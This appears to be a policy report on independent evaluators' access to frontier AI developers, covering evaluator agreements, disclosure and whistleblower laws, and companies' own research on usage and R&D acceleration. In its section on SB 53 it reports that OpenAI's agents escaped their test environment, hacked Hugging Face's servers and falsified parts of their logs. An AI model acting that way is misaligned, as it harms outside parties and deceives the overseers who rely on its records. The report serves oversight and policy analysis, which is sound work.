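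OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff, such as that a team ignored a series of alarms, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and how that limits its conclusions.

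Checking a casual remark before publishing it is reasonable, but OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to freely. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint may well keep quiet under that rule.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. It can't publish results about internal-only models. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to examine the internal workings of models during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Goodfire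 is therefore acting more like a contractor helping to improve the models than an auditor. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with the four OpenAI agreements. "Not reported" means neither Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms nor the published accounts of OpenAI's terms give the detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
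|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Not reported | Six | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | Not reported | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended | Not reported |
| Material | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Checkpoints, attempts at tasks and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documents | Internal workings of models during training |
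| Contact with employees | Not reported | Not reported | Approved staff; others on request | Approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits not reported |
| Publication approval | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Not reported | No general veto reported; restrictions on what staff say | Cannot publish results on internal-only models | Not reported |
| Redaction right | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information |

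Both companies have agreements with METR, so neither has adopted the idea of keeping embedded evaluators away from competitors, at least for whole organisations. They could still apply such a rule to individual evaluators.

### How close the terms come to employee-level access

An evaluator has employee-level access if she can use tools, read records and consult colleagues much as employees studying the same questions do. METR made a similar comparison in October, writing that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would typically have.

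OpenAI's agreements come closest to this on tools. They let evaluators sample from the checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which no previous test of a released OpenAI model allowed. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims. That may be true of the particular claims OpenAI and its assessors chose.

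The agreements also fall short on access to records and staff. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, which could cover much of what an evaluator might ask for.

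The narrow scopes may be an even greater limitation. An OpenAI employee who traces a problem to an earlier training run can probably examine that run, but METR would need a new agreement to do so. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and one of three safety researchers it had recently dismissed, similarly argued that the company was hiring auditors for specific jobs and quietly withdrawing Altman's promise.

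OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's claim about standards is largely correct. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that the field lacked even a common framework for describing evaluators' access, and the White House accord does not specify how independent reviews should work.

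The lack of a standard explains uncertainty about details better than it explains the gap between the promise and the agreements. Altman had offered his own standard when he compared evaluators with employees. By November, METR had published a detailed proposal, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it was offering less than METR proposed. Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it needed a short first phase to test its security arrangements before opening more systems. But the only specific plans for later phases are Transluce's second assessment, which the two organisations merely intend to conduct, and METR's assessment of the monitors, which is still under negotiation. Neither plan commits OpenAI to employee-level access by any date.

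Anthropic does better on the same tests, but fewer details are available to check. The company says METR's team can use internal systems much as Anthropic's risk assessors do, and METR did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings about its practices suggests that METR can examine whether the company keeps its commitments. Reuters does not report how long the team can stay, whether it can read Slack or whether it can interview employees in private.

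Anthropic's exclusions are mostly easy to defend. An evaluator rarely needs to know which customer sent a request, and a company would be unwise to show outsiders its lawyers' advice. Keeping the architecture secret is harder to reconcile with employee-level access. If a change to a model's design affected how much of its reasoning appeared in writing, an evaluator would want to know that before relying on a monitor that reads the reasoning. Anthropic also doesn't give every evaluator METR's top-tier terms. SecureBio needs approval to publish, a restriction Apollo does not appear to face at OpenAI.

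### What Anthropic's redactions did to METR's findings

A separate METR project gives some idea of how Anthropic uses its redaction rights. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this project began before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it. For this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms allow only narrowly defined redactions.

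METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

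Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR arrived at 1.9 times using the company's own index of test scores, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the company finished training three such models between July and October. An outsider relying on released models would have had no scores for them. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

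Direct access to employees' opinions was less useful. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. It also acknowledges that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

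McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that concern METR. This is a stronger defence than commercial secrecy alone, but it also means that Anthropic is most likely to remove the evidence most relevant to the danger. Narrower redaction rights may not help much if the company can still classify that evidence as sensitive.

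The redactions did less damage because METR had the right to describe them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could help further by checking METR's interpretation without making any of the evidence public.

The embedded evaluators have had little time to report. A 23 November copy of METR's list of updates contains nothing from the new OpenAI assessment, but the list is incomplete because it also omits the acceleration study. OpenAI has since published figures on the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how well they predict text. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI suggested using this measure to track the pace of progress. Anyone can use the figures without an agreement, but they don't measure how the models behave inside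 the company. If the teams assessing OpenAI began work when the company announced their agreements, Transluce will finish its first assessment around the end of December 2026 and Apollo in mid-March 2027.

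## What the law obliges developers to disclose, and to whom

METR and Apollo Research can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because those companies agreed to it. A law can force a company to disclose information, but most AI laws require disclosure to the public or a regulator, and very few require it to independent researchers. The table shows who receives what under four sets of rules.

| Rules | The public | Regulators | Auditors and evaluators | Independent researchers |
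|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request, safety reports, serious incidents | "Appropriate" access, under the code | No separate right |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessments and audit reports, with redactions | Data needed to check compliance | Access for yearly audits | Platform data, if an authority approves |
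| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | No required access | No separate right |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in the US Congress) | Safety framework, transparency reports, redacted audit reports | Incidents, catastrophic risks including those from internal use | Unredacted records at any time | No separate right |

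### What companies have to publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. A researcher can learn from the summary whether a large news site was an important source, but not whether the questions from a particular medical exam were in the data. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the rules applied.

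California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a model, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. A customer could already find most of this. The list doesn't include training compute, even though compute determines whether the law applies.

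Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and a framework explaining how they manage such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the company to use any.

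SB 53's rules about honesty are more useful to researchers. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate for the right to disclose redactions in its own reports. A researcher who finds that a company made a false statement can't sue, because only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

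### What only regulators see

The US government briefly required companies to report their training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to inform the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model weights. It also required reports on large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Outside researchers lost little directly, since the order gave them no right to see the reports.

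The AI Act has a similar limitation. Developers must document a model's architecture, size, training methods, data sources, compute and energy use, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that much of this information was not public. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

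Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or to the source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials and appointed experts must protect confidential information, so a researcher who joins such an evaluation may learn much that she can't publish. A scientific panel set up under the Act can warn the Commission about a model and ask it to request information, which gives outside experts some influence over what regulators look for.

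California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. METR needed the consent of four companies to study the same kind of risk for its Frontier Risk Report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with one for confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

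The summaries and incident reports that developers file are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that a report that hides their identities will probably leave out most of what a researcher would want. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

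### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but it did not require a report of the break-in. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the law's narrow, four-part definition of a "critical safety incident", which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

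| What a developer has to report | How it applies to the incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | Nobody reported any death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack can count, but the harm was nowhere near the required scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | The agents escaped their test environment, but nobody was hurt |
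| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which tested how well its models could hack. The exclusion seems narrower than that, because it appears only in the fourth part of the law's definition of an incident and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and METR's investigation later found that agents had falsified parts of their logs. Someone could therefore argue that the incident qualified, but they would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

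State officials did not agree that the incident qualified. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He said this before the outside investigators had made their last visit to OpenAI, and before their evidence about the falsified logs was public. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

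A broader definition might not have helped researchers much. OpenAI would have had 15 days to send Cal OES the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state would not have had to publish any of this. Researchers learned far more from what Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR reported voluntarily.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after opposition from OpenAI and others. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 in August 2026.

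### Access for auditors and evaluators

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires signatories to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to released models, including the models' written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

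On paper this is much better than the $1,000 in credits that the companies' researcher programmes offer. But the code largely leaves words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" undefined, and the signatory decides which evaluators qualify. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. The Commission could now challenge such a short period as inadequate, which it could not do then.

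California has regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two laws, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity, and their reports must describe the limits of the audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of officially credentialed auditors, called independent verification organisations.

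A company has some incentive to hire such an auditor, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the model. The incentive is uncertain, since SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California does require companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits under SB 1119, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Illinois has gone further than California on frontier models, as SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028.

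In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor given very little access can complain or resign but can't use the accord to make the company provide more. By contrast, a company that withholds documents the European Commission has requested under the AI Act can be fined.

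### Access for approved researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data that companies would rather not share. Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large. Researchers apply for non-public data through a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and explain why they need it to study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or children.

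If the coordinator approves a researcher's application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. The researcher has to make her results available free of charge. Applications opened in October 2025.

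Article 40 also lets researchers collect data already public on a platform, under lighter conditions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing this kind of access.

Chatbots don't fit easily into a law written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the duties begin only after designation, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Grok is covered to the extent that it is part of X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X introduced Grok's features.

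Designating ChatGPT could help researchers study how it answers questions about elections, or how often it directs users to unreliable websites. It would help less with research on the model itself, because Article 40 covers data about risks from the designated service. A coordinator would probably struggle to use the article to demand model weights, or records of a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

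### Protection for employees who report problems

Whistleblowers can tell regulators what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

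Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

SB 53 does not extend this protection to disclosures to journalists or independent researchers. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them. An embedded evaluator who works for METR or Apollo is probably not a covered employee, and she would have to rely on her contract and more general laws. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors and protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

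### Bills that would require more

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would create federal duties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as awaiting action in committee. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the introduced version's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, with no mention of death or injury. It might well have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which case the report would have gone to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

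Researchers would gain more from the audit rules. Large developers would have to undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted report. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. The verifier could subcontract specialised work, which might give some independent researchers access, but only for the verifier's purposes.

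The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full text was not yet public. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that the direction of AI legislation is unclear and that states may move faster.

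California may act sooner. On 18 November Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which CalMatters summarises in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They include mandatory independent testing, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom has drafted legislation and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office.

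Another recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. METR could study this at Anthropic only with the company's agreement, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Disclosure would help other researchers check claims about how fast AI research is accelerating, but only if the figures were made public and not just given to the state.

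### The case for a right of access, and the case against

A legal right of access would let researchers study a company that doesn't want them to. At present, a developer can refuse a critic and invite someone friendlier, or set the terms so narrowly that important questions go unanswered. OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, for example, and Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved. With a right like the one in Article 40, a public authority would judge whether the research was worthwhile, and researchers would have less reason to stay on good terms with the company. Several teams could also study the same incident and check each other's conclusions.

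The privacy objection applies to full conversations but hardly to totals. A coordinator could require researchers who need full conversations to work in a secure facility and take away only aggregated results.

Security is a better reason for limits. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety classifiers may learn how to bypass its safeguards. Giving thousands of academics a right to access would also create many more targets for thieves than the current arrangements with a few evaluators, one of which, METR, has already lost a key. But this objection hardly applies to disclosing training compute or summaries of past incidents from which the company has removed exploitable details.

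Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse researchers the access that paying customers already have. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted training data through an API, but companies already accept that risk when they sell access to customers. Trade secrecy is a much better reason to withhold details of training methods, which customers never see.

Technical tools could eventually make some of these conflicts easier to resolve. A researcher could run an approved test in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, without seeing the model or its data. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a particular claim about a model without revealing anything else. Charnock and colleagues think both tools will have to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

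A limited right to a developer's information would be easier to defend than a single right to all of it. Companies could publish compute totals and aggregate usage data, while an authority could approve individual requests for logs, training data or deeper access to models. The authority would need enough technical staff to judge a company's claim that a request was too dangerous, because otherwise it would probably have to accept the claim.

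## Research by the developers' own governance teams

Employees of a frontier developer already have much of the information that outside researchers might need a law to obtain, and some of them use it to study how AI affects society. Economists at OpenAI and Anthropic examine who uses the companies' products, what they use them for, and how this might affect jobs. Anthropic's societal impacts team has studied which values Claude expresses in real conversations. Policy researchers draft proposals for governments and advise their own company, for example on whether it is ready for more capable models.

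*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the companies hold conversation logs, incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. An employee can also ask the engineer who built a system to explain a puzzling result, and raise a problem before the company makes a decision.

A developer can decide whether its employees may publish, and outsiders know little about how it decides. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The best-known dispute came in 2020, when Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names from it. She left soon afterwards. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her.

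### Two studies of private conversations

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 with a report on about a million conversations from free and Pro accounts. It analysed them with Clio, a system that uses Claude to summarise conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Clio works in four steps:

- Claude notes the features of each conversation that interest the researchers, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out names and other personal details.
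- An algorithm groups conversations with similar summaries.
- Claude gives each group a title and description, and Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations.
- Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone, and analysts see those that pass.

For the Index, Claude also matched each conversation to one of about 20,000 work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Computing and mathematical tasks accounted for 37 per cent of conversations. Claude users did at least a quarter of the listed tasks with its help in about 36 per cent of occupations, and at least three quarters in only 4 per cent. Users worked with Claude in 57 per cent of conversations, for example by asking for feedback on a draft, and handed over the task in the other 43 per cent. Anthropic could not tell whether a conversation was for work, so a home cook's request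 for a menu might be counted as a chef's task.

Strauss and colleagues criticised Clio for covering people who used Anthropic's app but leaving out businesses that used the API. Anthropic partly filled this gap in September 2025 by adding a million API transcripts to the Index. Customers handed the task to the model in 77 per cent of these, compared with about half of app conversations. Anyone who relied on the first report would have underestimated how much businesses were automating.

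That same month, economists from OpenAI and Harvard published *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal information, and language models classified the messages, so the researchers didn't have to read them. To compare occupations, the team linked about 130,000 users to employment records in a secure computing environment, which released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

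Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent of the total in a year. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of messages, and programming only 4.2 per cent. The sample excluded business accounts, minors, and people who had opted out of OpenAI training on their chats. Some of the apparent shift away from work may therefore have come from employers moving staff to business accounts.

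Outsiders can reproduce the last stages of both studies. Anthropic published the share of conversations for each task, so an economist can recalculate the figures for occupations or compare them with wages. OpenAI published the instructions it gave its classifiers, so anyone can try them on other conversations. OpenAI also compared the classifiers with human judgements on 149 messages from a public collection of chats. But nobody outside the companies can draw a new sample, check whether the models sorted private conversations correctly, or use those conversations to study a question that the companies' researchers didn't ask.

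The large difference in programming suggests that Claude and ChatGPT had very different users, although the two studies defined their categories differently. To learn how people use AI in general, an economist would need comparable data from several companies.

### What company research neglects

Detailed usage studies like these are unusual. To find out what companies publish, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dating from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. Most papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability (383 corporate and 795 academic) and sort them into eight categories. They also searched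 titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk subjects.

Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias. Only 4 per cent of the company papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright. These gaps matter more because other researchers cite company papers so often. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for papers with authors at several institutions and counted 119,845 citations for 1,527 company papers on generative AI, or about 78 each. The universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858 citations, or about 22 each.

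Strauss and colleagues think that companies have little commercial reason to investigate or publicise harm from their own products. Their figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet only 6 per cent of their papers covered the same subjects, perhaps because they lacked the data. The study also counted only publications, so it can't distinguish research that a company never did from research that it did but didn't publish. It left out system cards, where companies report some of their work on these risks.

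Nicholas (2024) had already argued for giving outside researchers usage data in *Grounding AI Policy*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit. He argues that red teaming can show that a chatbot can give bad medical advice, but not how often people ask for it, so policymakers can't tell which harms deserve their limited resources. In one of his examples, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections after researchers found errors in several chatbots' answers. Nobody outside Google could judge whether the change did more to prevent misinformation than to block useful answers, because they didn't know how many people had used Gemini to ask about elections.

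Nicholas suggests three ways to share usage data. Users could donate their own chats, although volunteers may not be typical. Companies could publish statistics on sensitive areas such as health and education, which carries little privacy risk but lets them present the results to suit their interests. Companies could also give researchers direct access to chat logs or run queries for them. Direct access carries the greatest privacy risk, and even a complete log can be ambiguous. For example, someone who asks for help with an email about an unpaid bill might be a fraudster or just embarrassed to ask a colleague for money.

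The Economic Index and the ChatGPT study are close to his second option and have the weakness he expected. Running queries for outsiders seems a promising next step, because a system like Clio already keeps analysts from seeing the conversations. A company could let outside researchers choose the questions and publish every answer that passed its privacy checks.

### Companies measuring their own progress

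Governments that want to know how fast AI is advancing face a similar problem. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation.

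The scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Most of the change took place between AL3 and AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

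Claude may misjudge its own contribution, and using a second Claude model as the judge may not help if both make the same mistakes. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. The score also depends on the cut-off, because a task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it adds to the 26 per cent even if staff work in much the same way as before. The index measures who does the work, so a high score doesn't show how much faster the company is progressing.

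Outsiders can't repeat the ratings without Anthropic's internal records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures. It also disclosed how it divided its computing power, which hardly any developer had done. In one week in July, about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety work. Anthropic calls this estimate conservative, but the company itself decides which work counts as safety.

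OpenAI chose a different measure. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures for how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen in training. The measure is log-perplexity, where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens

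Lower values mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 and 40 per cent respectively (geometric means). Pachocki reports that a later model, which scored about 0.76 (47 per cent on the same assumption), began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects further major abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which abilities.

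Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have better ways to monitor AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists weaknesses he concedes, including that companies use different test data and that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved greatly over those almost three years. The second weakness is therefore serious, because a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

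OpenAI tested the models on a private snapshot of its own code. Outsiders do not have access to the test or to most of the base models. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, got permission to use the test and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. This score is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's result shows that another developer can use the measure, but it is not a check on OpenAI's own scores.

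The explanation for the trend is even harder to check. Perplexity fell steeply in 2026, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. But METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The two companies may differ, or they may have measured different things, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

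### Staff who wanted to publish more freely

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later advised it on how ready it and the rest of the world were for highly capable AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote on his blog that he wanted to work more independently and on issues affecting the whole industry. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some restrictions were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but they had become too much for him. He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular finding. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflict of interest.

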